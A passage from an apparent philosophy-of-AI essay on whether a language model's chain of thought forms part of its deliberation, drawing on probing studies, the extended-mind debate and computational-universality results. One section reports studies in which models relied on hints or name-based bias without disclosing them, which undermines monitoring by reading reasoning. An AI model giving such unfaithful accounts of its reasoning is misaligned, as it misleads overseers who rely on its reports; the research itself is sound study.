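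where x<sub>i</sub> is +1 for one target letter, −1 for the other and 0 for anything else. The sign of the final z gives the answer, so every target letter should count equally.

When the models had to answer at once, they did little better than guessing. Xue and colleagues estimated that the last few letters influenced these answers far more than the rest. When the models could write first, they did much better and gave nearly equal weight to every letter. Over ten practice games with feedback, the models' direct answers became worse and more confident.

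In the chains that Xue and colleagues examined closely, the models went back over the series and wrote down counts, then attended partly to those counts when answering. This suggests that the models build a tally in the text that they had not built while reading the letters. Writing does not seem to help by letting the models look at all the letters evenly when they answer, because their attention to the original letters still went mostly to the first and last ones.

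The evidence for this is correlational, because Xue and colleagues did not change the written counts. Boman describes an experiment that could test the idea. Researchers would compare the model's own steps with a correct set that they supply, the same set with one small error, and irrelevant text of the same length. If the answer followed an altered count but irrelevant text did not help, the model would be using the content of the tally to reach its answer.

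### Writing on after the answer is settled

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's answer from an unfinished chain of thought, to find out when the model settles on it. The first used a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's hidden states as input. The second made the model answer immediately. In the third, another language model read the chain and judged whether it had reached a conclusion. If the first two methods succeed well before the third, the model is writing as though it were undecided when the answer is already available. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

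They tested DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model with 120 billion. On a corrected version of MMLU, the probe could often predict the answer from the start. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe did poorly at first and improved as the chain went on. They also measured the difference between how quickly the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose, where 0 means that both rose at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the two tests was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

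When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, the probe predicted its answer with more than 90% confidence before the chain of thought began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. In a question about Python, however, the model first leaned towards an answer that would be correct in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. The model then wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer, so the model can still change an answer that the probe predicts with high confidence.

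Reconsideration, backtracking or a sudden realisation appeared in about 2% of DeepSeek-R1's steps when the probe was confident throughout, and in about 4.5% otherwise. This is evidence that such steps often reflect real uncertainty, but it is weaker than the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in belief. The results also do not show whether the writing causes the shifts. Reconsiderations tended to follow a shift in DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU and to precede one in GPT-OSS, and the pattern depended on how the researchers defined a shift.

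Even on harder questions, a chain can include many unnecessary steps. When DeepSeek-R1 was stopped once the probe's confidence reached 80%, it kept 97% of its performance on GPQA-Diamond and used half the tokens.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied nine smaller models on seven sets of problems. They counted a model as committed when they could decode the correct answer from its hidden states with a probability above 30%, and checked whether the answer had also appeared in the text. The two measures agreed on only 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches they detected, the model kept writing while the answer decoded from its hidden states barely changed. Replacing the text of such steps had almost no effect on accuracy.

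Li, Yang and colleagues also found that agreement tended to be lowest where chains of thought improved accuracy most. This seems to conflict with Boppana and colleagues' finding that harder questions bring more genuine reasoning. However, the pattern depended mainly on one set of planning problems, and a rank-based correlation was not statistically significant. The two groups also measured different things. A probability of 30% is far from a firm decision, and Li, Yang and colleagues tracked only the correct answer, so a model committed to a wrong one would count as uncommitted. A few early steps could also settle a hard problem, making the chain useful even if all the later steps were superfluous.

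### Steps that matter but do not tell the whole story

A chain of thought is usually called faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Turpin and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by prompting the model with worked examples that biased it towards a particular answer. According to Lanham and colleagues, the model could give that answer while its chain of thought contained a different explanation and didn't mention the examples.

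Models trained to reason also often rely on hints without mentioning them. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by putting hints in the questions. In many of the tests, models that used a hint revealed it less than 20% of the time, although the rate was much higher in others. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such hints more often than ordinary models did, with large differences between types of hint.

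In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers considers chains of thought as one way to track an AI system's beliefs and goals, but he cautions that what a system writes may not match what is going on inside it.

But an incomplete report can still affect the answer. Macar and colleagues showed this with hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint from the question, gave the model the first few sentences of the chain, and let it continue 100 times. The model chose the hinted answer more often as they included more of the chain, and the rate usually rose gradually, with no single decisive sentence.

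The hint had therefore influenced which facts the model recalled and how it presented them, and those choices led to the wrong answer even after the hint was removed. The hint also seems to have made the model less likely to reconsider, because the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in chains with a hint. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". They found something similar when a model screened job applicants. Its decisions varied with the ethnicity and gender that an applicant's name suggested, though its chains almost never mentioned either. On average, differences in which sentences appeared in the chain statistically accounted for 77.5% of the effect.

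*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports a more direct intervention, in which researchers inserted thoughts into a model's reasoning, such as the idea that it should avoid mentioning Lincoln. DeepSeek-R1 normally gave the expected answer 99.7% of the time. This fell to 43.6% when the inserted thought gave a plausible reason and to 26.4% when the reason was extreme. The model disclosed the influence in 35.3% of the plausible cases and 5.1% of the extreme ones.

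A test for mentioning a hint and a test for using the text can thus give opposite results on the same chain. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) looks for such chains by taking those that fail the first test because they omit the hint, and replacing each with three dots. If the answer changes, the chain counts as faithful by the second test. This is a generous use of "faithful", since a chain can determine an answer and still give a misleading account of it.

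The second test is the relevant one for the loop view, because the written steps can be part of the reasoning without describing all of it. The totals in the driver's table could determine the choice of route even if the model never wrote down why it had considered only those tours. Unfaithful chains are a serious problem for anyone who wants to monitor a model by reading its reasoning, but they do not show that the text plays no part in the reasoning.

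### Why the location can change

Whether the text takes part in the reasoning depends on both the question and the model. DeepSeek-R1 could predictably say what "New World Order" meant before it wrote anything, whereas a much smaller model might have to write out steps to reach an answer. As models improve, the same question can stop needing written steps, as happened with some of Greenblatt's three-hop questions. The text's role can also change within a chain, if the model uses the text to reach an answer and then keeps writing.

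Defenders of the loop view therefore need to limit their claim that the whole loop deliberates to cases where a model evaluates options in the text and its answer depends on that evaluation. A chain of thought alone doesn't establish this, and neither does an improvement in accuracy that filler might also have produced. Defenders of the network view also cannot conclude from performative chains that written steps never matter, because in Macar and colleagues' experiment the text carried the influence of a hint that the network could no longer access.

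A defender of the network view can accept the results of all these experiments. If someone changed the figures in an accountant's ledger, the accountant would reach different conclusions, but most people would say that the accountant had been misled, not that the ledger was part of the accountant's mind. The experiments therefore don't settle whether the written steps are part of the reasoning or only influence it. Some philosophers of science propose settling such questions by testing whether changing the part affects the whole and changing the whole affects the part.

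## The extended-mind argument applied to a model and its own text

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The Extended Mind* that a notebook can be part of a mind if its owner relies on it in the right way. Supporters of the loop view can use this criterion to distinguish the parts of a thinker from its tools. But Clark and Chalmers were writing about people, who can think without a notebook, whereas a network does nothing until it has text as input.

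### Tetris and the notebook

Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape mentally or press a button to rotate it on the screen. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds mentally and about 300 with the button, including the time to select the button. They also found that players often press the button to see whether a shape will fit, not only to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates the image as fast as the computer does. They expect people to accept the implant's rotation as part of the player's thinking, and they argue that rotation with the button should count too because it does the same job.

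Under what philosophers call the parity principle, something in the world is part of a cognitive process when it functions as a process that we would readily call cognitive if it happened in the head. Clark and Chalmers apply the principle to cases where a person and an object affect each other, and removing the object would reduce what the person can do, much as removing part of the brain would. For example, they consider it "part of thought" when a Scrabble player shuffles tiles to look for words.

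Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is about belief. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the museum, finds the same address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory. They also imagine a duplicate of Otto whose notebook lists the museum on 51st Street. The two men are physically identical from the skin inwards, but on this account they have different beliefs.

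Four features make Otto's case convincing, according to Clark and Chalmers:

1. Constancy: he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
2. Easy access: he can get at the information without difficulty.
3. Automatic endorsement: he accepts what he reads there straight away.
4. Past endorsement: he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

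They consider the first three crucial and leave open whether belief requires the fourth.

Deliberation is a process, so Tetris is a closer parallel to a model's reasoning than Otto's beliefs are. But the totals in the driver's problem also have to work as memory, because the model writes them and reads them later. The four conditions are a way to test whether they do.

### Testing the conditions on a context

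The results depend on where the text came from and what has happened to it:

| Text | Constancy | Easy access | Automatic endorsement | Past endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A total the model wrote and relies on | yes | yes | yes | only in the sense that the model wrote it |
| A total the model wrote and now doubts | yes | yes | no | only in the sense that the model wrote it |
| Distances the user supplied | yes | yes | usually | no |
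| A total that has dropped out of the context | no | no | no | only in the sense that the model wrote it |

A context is more constantly present than Otto's notebook, because the network never runs without its context, while Otto showers without his notebook. But to count as constant, the text must also be used, and attention may give a line almost no weight. When DeepSeek-R1 went through four options after its answer was already predictable, those lines were available to the network but may not have affected the answer.

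Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, separate availability from use in a similar way. They studied AI agents that save facts in a store outside the context. A fast store makes the facts available, they argue, but only the design of the loop can ensure that the agent looks them up and acts on them. They also turn easy access into arithmetic. Suppose that memory may take up a share β of the total time, a reasoning step takes r seconds and a lookup takes c seconds. The number of lookups that the agent can afford in each step is

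f<sub>max</sub> = (β / (1 − β)) × (r / c).

With β at 10% and one-second steps, an agent can make about 953 lookups per step if the memory store runs inside its program, but only 0.36 if the store is in the cloud. In one experiment, Khan and Lipizzi limited the time for memory in each turn and had the agent check the store before acting to avoid repeating itself. With the fast store, none of its 12 actions was redundant. With a delay of 110 milliseconds, it did not have time to check, and an average of 7.2 actions were redundant. By their measure, Otto's notebook is long-term memory, not working memory, because finding a page takes longer than a step of thought. A model's own context needs no separate lookup, since attention reads it during every pass.

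A model loses access to text that drops out of its context. Khan and Lipizzi gave four GPT-5 models five facts to remember and a context too short to keep them. The models recalled none. With an outside store, they recalled between 3.6 and 4.8 on average, and the store still held every fact they missed, but the agent's single lookup had not returned it. The models recalled all five when told to restate the facts in every reply, which kept the facts in the context. Clark and Chalmers say that we would hesitate to credit a person with a belief if she could recall it only with a struggle and mixed results. By that standard, text that has left the context is no longer part of the loop's memory, and an unreliable lookup only partly restores it.

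Endorsement, as a condition for belief, can be too strict for deliberation, because text that a model doubts can still contribute to its reasoning. The model that counted the binary digits of 66666 came to reject its first answer, 20, and so no longer believed it, but that answer prompted the check that led to the correct one. The driver's model likewise writes H-P-R-Q-H to compare it with other tours, and the tour is part of the comparison even though the model doesn't choose it. The model has to accept or check the totals for the comparison to work, but it doesn't have to endorse every option it considers.

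The user's distances raise a problem about past endorsement that Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, posed for Otto. Otto can telephone directory enquiries at any time, and he accepts whatever number the operator gives him. The first three conditions therefore imply that he already believes every number in the directory, which is absurd. Requiring past endorsement avoids this. But conscious endorsement happens inside the head, so the requirement gives what happens there the special status that Clark and Chalmers wanted to deny it.

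A user could create the same problem for a language model by pasting a telephone directory into the context. It would be odd to say the system believes every entry before anyone asks for a number, yet nothing in the loop clearly corresponds to conscious endorsement. Writing a token is a poor substitute for endorsement, because the sampler may have drawn "30" when the network strongly favoured "20". A defender of the loop view can avoid the problem by making no claim about belief and saying only that the distances are material for the deliberation and the totals are steps in it.

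### The argument for the loop view

A defender can build an argument for the loop view from the parity principle, Sloman's account of deliberation and the experiments on written steps:

1. To deliberate is to form representations of options, evaluate them, and let the evaluation determine what one concludes or does.
2. In some runs of a language model, the written text holds options and evaluations, later passes read them, and the conclusion depends on what they say.
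3. If hidden states did the same job without any writing, they would count as part of the deliberation.
4. Anything that does a job outside the network is part of the deliberation if it would count as part of it inside the network.
5. So in those runs, the written text is part of the deliberation.
6. Writing and using the text takes repeated forward passes, a sampler, and a program that adds each token to the context.
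7. The system that deliberates is the one whose parts together carry out the deliberation.
8. So in those runs, the loop deliberates.

The claim about hidden states parallels the Tetris example. A network might compare the three tours in a single pass, an ordinary model might write out the totals, and a model that reasons without words might carry the totals forward as a vector. Someone who accepts the vector as part of the deliberation needs a reason to exclude the written totals. Pointing out that the vector stays inside the network isn't enough, because the two views disagree about whether that boundary matters.

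Experiments such as Lanham and colleagues' support the empirical claim that a model's conclusions sometimes depend on the text it writes. The extended-mind argument does not cover reasoning that a model writes after its answer is settled.

The argument is easier to resist when it moves from the parts of a process to the system that performs it. Someone could accept that the text is part of the deliberation and still insist that only the network deliberates, just as a violin is part of a performance but we say that the violinist plays the sonata. *The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026) rejects this division for a transformer that works with an indexed set of files, and describes the combination as "a different cognitive system" rather than a transformer with a tool. According to Mainen, this holds only if the model consults the files, and a model that answers without the index because it can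 already produce the answer is a closed system.

### What is left when the text is taken away

Without his notebook, Otto still talks, wants things and decides where to go, whereas a network's parameters do nothing until a program runs them on some text. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark's remark that human cognition is "organism centered even when it is not organism bound". Otto and a violinist are both organisms that exist before they pick up a notebook or a violin. It is not obvious that the loop of network, context and sampler has a similar centre.

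Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, encountered this difficulty with a chatbot called Digital Andy. They divided 58 of Clark's publications into short passages and stored them in a database. When a user asks a question, an app finds the passages closest to it in meaning and adds them to an OpenAI model's prompt. When asked "Who is Otto?" without the passages, the model explained that Otto is a Germanic name, but with them it described the man with the notebook.

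But the model also gave the right answer without the passages when it was told to impersonate Clark, so it must already have learned about Otto in training. Smart and colleagues do not think this redundancy matters, as long as the retrieved text shapes the answer. Someone who could multiply 777 by 999 in their head may still do it on paper, and the paper then plays the same role as it would for someone who could not. The same reasoning defends the loop view against the objection that a network could have added up the driver's three tours in one pass.

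They had more trouble with who does the retrieving. Otto opens his own notebook, whereas the app selects the passages before the model has done anything. Smart, the lead author, concludes that Digital Andy is not an extended system, although not all of his co-authors agree. He thinks the problem disappears in newer systems where the model decides when to search. A model writing out its reasoning falls somewhere in between. A program gives it the whole context at every pass, whether or not the model needs it, but the model's probabilities largely determine what goes into the text, and attention selects which parts of it to use.

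The loop view has two versions because the extended-mind argument assumes an organism, and a language model has none. In the modest version, a network already thinks during a single pass, and the text extends that thinking as a notebook extends Otto's. The parity principle applies directly to this version, but the argument needs evidence that a single pass can think. The best available evidence is a model's plan to end a line with "rabbit", which falls short of showing deliberation.

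On the more radical version, no part of the loop thinks on its own. The text then has no mind to extend, just as one nerve cell doesn't extend the mind of another. Clark and Chalmers's conditions are also hard to apply, because there is no separate thinker to consult or endorse the text. This version has to rely on the definition of deliberation and on Sloman's point that a deliberative system can consist of reactive parts.

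The contrast with Otto is not that sharp, because a brain also needs things from outside, such as oxygen, and we don't count air as part of the thinker. A fairer comparison is between Otto without his notebook and a network that has the user's question but none of its own writing. Such a network can name the element whose atomic number matches a person's age at death, and it can sometimes do much more. The modest version therefore seems right for problems that a network can partly solve in one pass. The radical version is more plausible for long chains of dependent steps, where no single pass appears to weigh the options.

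Clark's more recent work does not choose between them. Mainen reports that in 2025 Clark extended the original thesis to generative AI and treated language models as candidates for this sort of coupling. Clark discusses human minds there, and the AI system serves as the notebook. Whether a person's mind can include a chatbot is a separate question from whether the chatbot's own text is part of its reasoning.

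Another comparison treats the network as a computer's processor, the context as its working memory, and an outside database as its disk. The processor does the computing, which suits the network view. But people say that a computer plays chess, not that its processor does, which suits the loop view. The comparison also understates the network's role, because a trained network already has a great deal of knowledge in its parameters and may need only a short question, while a processor can't play chess until a chess program is in memory.

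According to Clark and Chalmers, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, suggested that even the brain's own memory could be viewed as an external resource that the real inner processes search. They object that this would make the mind too small for most people's tastes. The same objection applies to anyone who excludes a model's context on the ground that it is only memory.

### Causing a thought and being part of one

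Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa have long argued that Clark and Chalmers confuse coupling with constitution. They say the interaction between a person and a notebook, however fast and reliable, cannot show that the notebook is part of the thinking. Rupert makes a related point about explanation. A historian has to know about the German economy of the 1920s to fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland, but that economy was not part of the invasion. Similarly, a written "20" might be essential to explaining a model's answer without being part of the model's deliberation.

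Khan and Lipizzi concede that no measurement of coupling could prove constitution. They claim only that a fast store can do the job that researchers already call working memory. This reply depends on functionalism, the theory that a state is mental because of the job it does, not what it is made of. The loop view makes the same assumption when it infers from what the text does that the text is part of the deliberation. Someone who rejects functionalism can accept every experiment on written steps and still reject that conclusion.

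The philosopher Carl Craver proposed distinguishing the parts of a mechanism from its surroundings by testing for influence in both directions, from part to whole and from whole to part. The driver's totals can pass this test. An altered total changes the recommended tour if the model relies on its text, and a request for the longest tour changes line 5 to 31. But an accountant's ledger also passes, since false entries lead to false conclusions and a new assignment leads to new entries. The test therefore supports the loop view only for people willing to count the ledger as part of the accountant's reasoning.

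Supporters of the radical version can also reply that the charge of confusing coupling with constitution depends on having already identified a thinker to which the text is merely coupled. If nothing smaller than the loop thinks, there is no such thinker. This reply answers the charge but doesn't show that the loop thinks. Smart and colleagues suggest that readers who are uneasy about calling such systems cognitive can call them extended computations instead. The loop is clearly an extended computation, but defenders of the network view can agree with that.

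Adams and Aizawa also object that genuine thoughts have meaning of their own, whereas marks in a notebook, such as the numeral "20", have meaning only because of how people use them. One answer is that people also think with symbols whose meaning depends on use, for instance when they picture the digits of a sum. Adams and Aizawa could reply that the picturing involves other states that have meaning of their own.

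The objection could rule out a language model's network along with its text. The network was trained on human writing, so the meaning of its hidden states may be borrowed too, in which case nothing in the system would count as thinking. However, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) test language models against several theories of what makes an internal state represent something, and argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the models do well. If they are right, the hidden states could have meaning of their own while the written "20" does not, which would favour the network view. The written token might still get a second meaning from how later passes use it. Levy and colleagues raise this possibility when they warn that a phrase could work as a code inside the model.

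### Whether tool use explains as much

Rupert contrasts extended cognition with a more cautious view, in which thinking depends heavily on tools but the tools remain outside the mind. The cautious view is close to the network view. Rupert argues that if both accounts explain the same facts, we should prefer the cautious one because it requires less change to what we already believe.

He also argues that notebooks and memory behave too differently to belong in one theory. In a standard experiment, people learn a list of couples, such as John and Sally. The experimenter then says everyone has divorced and remarried, so John is now with Mary. The old pairs make the new ones harder to learn. Someone who writes both lists in a notebook has no such difficulty. People also remember a pair of words such as "cow" and "ball" better if they make up their own sentence to link them, but a notebook preserves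 a sentence equally well whoever wrote it.

One reply is that the parts of a system need not resemble each other. Robert Wilson and Clark, in a passage quoted in *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet*, describe processes in which the inner and outer contributions are "highly distinct in nature, yet deeply integrated and complementary". *From computers to cultivation* lists this idea, the complementarity principle, as an alternative to parity. It would suit a loop in which the network transforms information and the text preserves it. But Otto's case was persuasive largely because his notebook closely resembled Inga's memory, and the complementarity principle gives up that resemblance.

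A context is also less like a notebook than Rupert's examples might suggest. Khan and Lipizzi cite evidence that models tend to miss facts in the middle of a long context, and people also remember the middle of a list worst. Macar and colleagues found that sentences a model had generated itself affected its decisions more than similar sentences from elsewhere, which resembles the memory advantage people get from making up their own sentences. These parallels are loose and don't show that the context is memory. The effects probably result from how the network reads, and a person reading a notebook carelessly can also miss the middle.

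Rupert's preference for the cautious view has less force for language models than for Otto. People already have a rough idea of where Otto ends, and moving that boundary means revising it. They have no such settled idea about language models, and often use "the model" for the whole running system. Talk of tool use also implies a user who existed before the tool and can put it down, which poorly describes a network that starts each pass with only its parameters, the text and a cache.

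It is still hard to meet Rupert's challenge for language models, which is to find something that extended cognition explains and tool use cannot. A defender of the loop view might cite Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems, since the range of problems a transformer can solve depends on how much it writes. But a defender of the network view can reply that a network solves more problems when it has more room to write. Both views also predict the same answers in all the experiments on changing, cutting and replacing written steps, so the case for the loop view has to rest on simplicity or on what we mean by deliberation.

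### Only what is active now

In *The Narrow Mind*, Brie Gertler agrees with Clark and Chalmers that Otto's notebook has the same status as Inga's stored memories, but argues that neither is strictly part of a mind. Gertler counts only occurrent states as part of a mind, meaning thoughts, sensations and desires that are active at the moment. The notebook affects where Otto goes only by giving him an occurrent belief when he reads it. A duplicate of Otto whose notebook said "51st" would still walk to 53rd Street, as Otto does, if he misread it as "53rd".

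The same reasoning applies to the driver's route. The written "20" affects the answer only through the network's activity in the passes that read it. If that activity stayed the same, changing the written number would not change the answer. On this view, deliberation could happen only in the forward passes.

Gertler also imagines that Otto has a twin, Ingo, who shares the notebook. If its entries are beliefs, the twins share those beliefs, and neither has the special access to his own mind that people normally seem to have. Transcripts are routinely shared in this way. A user can read a model's chain of thought as easily as the model can on its next forward pass, and several models could continue from the same text.

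Clark and Chalmers anticipated a view like this and objected that it reduces the self to "a mere bundle of occurrent states". Gertler answers by comparing the self to the cars made by a factory, which belong together because they have the same origin, although the factory is not a car. Likewise, a person's passing thoughts belong together because one continuous organism produces them.

The transcript, together with the cache built from it, can explain why the passes that wrote lines 2 and 5 belong to one deliberation about one driver. A language model's parameters don't link these passes the way the factory links the cars, because every conversation uses the same parameters. Gertler could reply that the transcript links the passes without being part of what they do, just as the factory does for the cars. That reply is consistent, but the network view would still depend on the text to determine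 which passes make up a deliberation.

Gertler's argument is also mainly about beliefs and desires, and she sets aside the claim that processes can extend beyond the brain. A model writing out a total is carrying out a step, so it is more like the Scrabble player shuffling tiles than like Otto with his notebook closed. Even if the mind includes only what is active now, it remains open whether that activity can include writing.

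### Talking to oneself

Otto writes down facts he may need weeks later. A model reasoning about a route writes a word and reads it back on the next pass, which is more like talking to oneself. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner develops this comparison from a disagreement between the psychologists Jean Piaget and Lev Vygotsky.

Piaget and Vygotsky both noticed that young children talk to themselves. Piaget thought that children did this because they had not yet learned to communicate properly, and that it served no purpose. Vygotsky thought that it helped them solve problems. A child who recites a rhyme about rabbit ears while tying a shoelace uses the words to remember the next step and stay focused on the task. Vygotsky argued that this speech gradually becomes a mutter and then falls silent, but continues to guide thought. Similarly, a model's chain of thought could be a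 by-product or could help the model solve the problem.

Later experiments partly support Vygotsky. Adults who have to keep repeating a sentence become worse at combining the shape of a room with other cues to find their bearings. But some people report almost no inner speech and can still reason. They do worse on tests of rhyming and verbal memory, yet seem to switch between tasks about as well as others. Buckner concludes that inner speech is one strategy among several. He also suggests that a pause or an "um" might give people time for hidden computation, as filler tokens can for a model.

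Inner speech resembles a chain of thought more than a notebook does in one respect, because the thinker produces it and uses it immediately. But unlike inner speech, a chain of thought stays exactly as the model wrote it, and other people can read and edit it, as they can a notebook. Comparing a chain of thought to inner speech also avoids the question of whether something outside the head can be part of thinking, since inner speech is already inside. It doesn't settle whether inner speech is part of thinking or only expresses thoughts that take place elsewhere.

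Buckner himself treats a language model as a counterpart of the human language faculty, one component of a larger mind that also includes perception, memory, imagination and lasting goals. He therefore locates the mind in neither the network nor the loop of network and text. He is thinking mainly of "pure" language models such as GPT-3, and acknowledges that developers have been adding some of the missing parts. One of his examples is a Google robot with an "inner monologue". One module describes the scene, another reports whether each action succeeded, and both add sentences to the text that the language model reads. When the robot failed to lift a block and the text recorded that it was too heavy, the language model proposed finding a lighter one.

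In that robot, the text coordinates several systems, and Buckner would look for the thinker in all of them together. This is a stricter standard than the working definition of deliberation. A loop that compares three tours could meet the definition without seeing anything, wanting anything or remembering an earlier conversation, so a critic might conclude that the definition is too weak.

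## The objection that a loop makes deliberation too cheap

A critic could use an old result in computer science to argue that the working definition is too weak. A few fixed rules for reading and writing a memory, applied repeatedly, are enough to carry out any computation. These rules can be so simple that nobody would say they think. So if a loop with a memory were enough for deliberation, almost any controller with a memory it could read and write would deliberate.

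The objection is strongest against the main theoretical argument for the loop view. Letting a transformer with a fixed number of layers write text and read it back expands the problems it can solve from TC<sup>0</sup> to everything in P, which seems to show that part of the reasoning happens in the text. But a loop adds even more computing power to a short table of symbols. If the added power showed that a language model's loop deliberates, it would show the same for the table's loop.

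### A language model as a processor

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, turned a language model into a general-purpose computer without retraining it. By itself, a deterministic model that reads texts of limited length is only a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Schuurmans connected Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to an outside memory that stores text under names. On each cycle, a short program fetches the next prompt from this memory, fills in any stored values it refers to, and sends it to the model. The program then saves whatever the model's reply specifies, including the name of the next prompt.

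Schuurmans aimed to imitate a universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine if its tape starts with the right description. The machine chosen was one of the smallest known, with 15 states and two symbols. In state A, for example, it moves right after reading either symbol, then switches to state B if it read a 0 or stays in state A if it read a 1. Each state became a prompt, usually with an if-then statement for the model to evaluate. Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 cases, but one state does the same thing with both symbols, which leaves 29. The model got all 29 right at temperature zero, so the system can imitate the machine for as many steps as its memory allows.

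Schuurmans calls the model's behaviour brittle. Some other models failed, and even this one could not reliably handle if-then-else statements. The outside program stored the tape and kept track of the head's position, while the model only had to evaluate conditions that would each take one line of ordinary code.

### Two thousand rules and a queue

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, replaced the outside memory with the text itself, arranged as a queue. At each step, the model reads the first two symbols and writes one or two new ones at the end, and the reading window moves forward by one symbol. Hao Wang studied such systems in 1963 and called them Lag systems.

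A Turing machine's head has to move both ways, which is difficult to arrange when the text only goes round in one direction. Suppose the string is a b C d, where the capital letter marks the head. The rule is to copy the first letter to the end, as a capital if the second letter is a capital and in lower case otherwise. The string changes as follows:

a b C d → b C d a → C d a B → d a B c

After three steps, the head has moved from c to b, one place to the left. Moving it to the right takes a more complicated set of rules and n(n − 1)<sup>2</sup> + n + 1 steps, where n is the length of the string. For 100 symbols, that is about 980,000 steps.

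The researchers translated the 15-state machine into 2,027 rules of this form. They put the whole list into a prompt for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and tested the model on every rule. It gave the right output each time. The model's input is always just the list and two symbols, so these tests cover every possible case.

The model only has to find two symbols in a list and copy what comes after them. Schuurmans and colleagues point out that a 4-gram model can do this too. A 4-gram model is a table of four-symbol sequences, like those that simple text generators use to predict the next word from the previous three. With a suitable table and this kind of loop, it can simulate any Turing machine. The loop must sometimes let it write two symbols in one step, or the string never grows.

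Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, repeated the test with Llama 4, an open model from Meta, and a shorter list of 1,857 rules. They also tested small networks with random parameters. A random network cannot follow a prompt, so they kept the network fixed and trained an encoder to choose an input vector for each symbol and a decoder to translate the outputs back. They tried three designs with 30 random starts each. When the vectors had 64 numbers, every network followed all the rules.

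Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training improves a language model's "programmability", which is how easily someone can find a prompt that produces the behaviour they want, but does not give the model its computing power. The encoder and decoder may account for much of the result, because the researchers trained them on the same rules they used in the test. Even so, the result supports the critic's objection, since it shows that a loop can be universal when the network inside it has learned nothing.

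### A transformer that runs programs

The queue is far too slow for practical use. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues designed a transformer that is closer to an ordinary computer, with hand-set weights and an input that holds both instructions and data. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a fast version built at the AI company Percepta. It has seven layers and vectors of 36 numbers, and its weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level language that programmers can compile C into. The context holds the program. When the program adds 3 and 5, the transformer writes 3, then 5, then 8, along with markers that record how its stack of stored values grows and shrinks.

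Programs constantly overwrite their memory, but a transformer can only add to its text. To read memory slot i, it therefore has to find the token that stored something there. A token that wrote to slot j has the key (2j, −j<sup>2</sup>), and the query for slot i is (i, 1). Attention multiplies them to get

2ij − j<sup>2</sup> = i<sup>2</sup> − (i − j)<sup>2</sup>,

which is largest when j = i. Because each key has only two numbers, a geometric method can find the best match among t earlier tokens in about log t steps, without checking them all. The system writes more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor and solved a famously difficult Sudoku in under three minutes.

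Whether this system ever deliberates depends on the program. Adding 3 and 5 involves no options. A typical Sudoku solver tries a digit, works out what follows, and removes the digit if it leads to a contradiction, which is much closer to the working definition of deliberation. Only the text differs between the two cases, since the network and sampler are the same.

### A table of conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and types the next sentence from it. The machine could talk like an intelligent person, but Block argues that it has no intelligence. He uses the example to defend psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the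 information processing that produces it. A reply called *Behaviorism and psychologism* agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

Block's machine is a loop too, since it uses its own earlier sentences, along with the other person's, to look up its reply. With greedy decoding, a language model's network assigns one next token to each context, so a similar table with an entry for every context could replace the network and produce exactly the same text. If the vocabulary had 131,072 tokens and the context held 200 of them, the number of entries would have 1,024 digits.

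This table would pass every test that consists of editing the text. If someone changed the driver's first total from 20 to 30, the table would also have an entry for the altered text, with the answer the network would have given. So passing such tests doesn't prove that a system evaluates anything. A network that can add uses the same operations to get 20 from 5, 4, 3 and 8 as it does to get 21 from 5, 4, 3 and 9. The table has a separate entry for each sum, calculated in advance by whoever filled it in.

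The table is less of a problem in practice, because a real network has far too few parameters to store a separate answer for every possible text. If it handles many new cases correctly, it probably uses a more general procedure. But the example shows that "evaluate" in the working definition has to refer to how a system reaches its result.

### Four conditions

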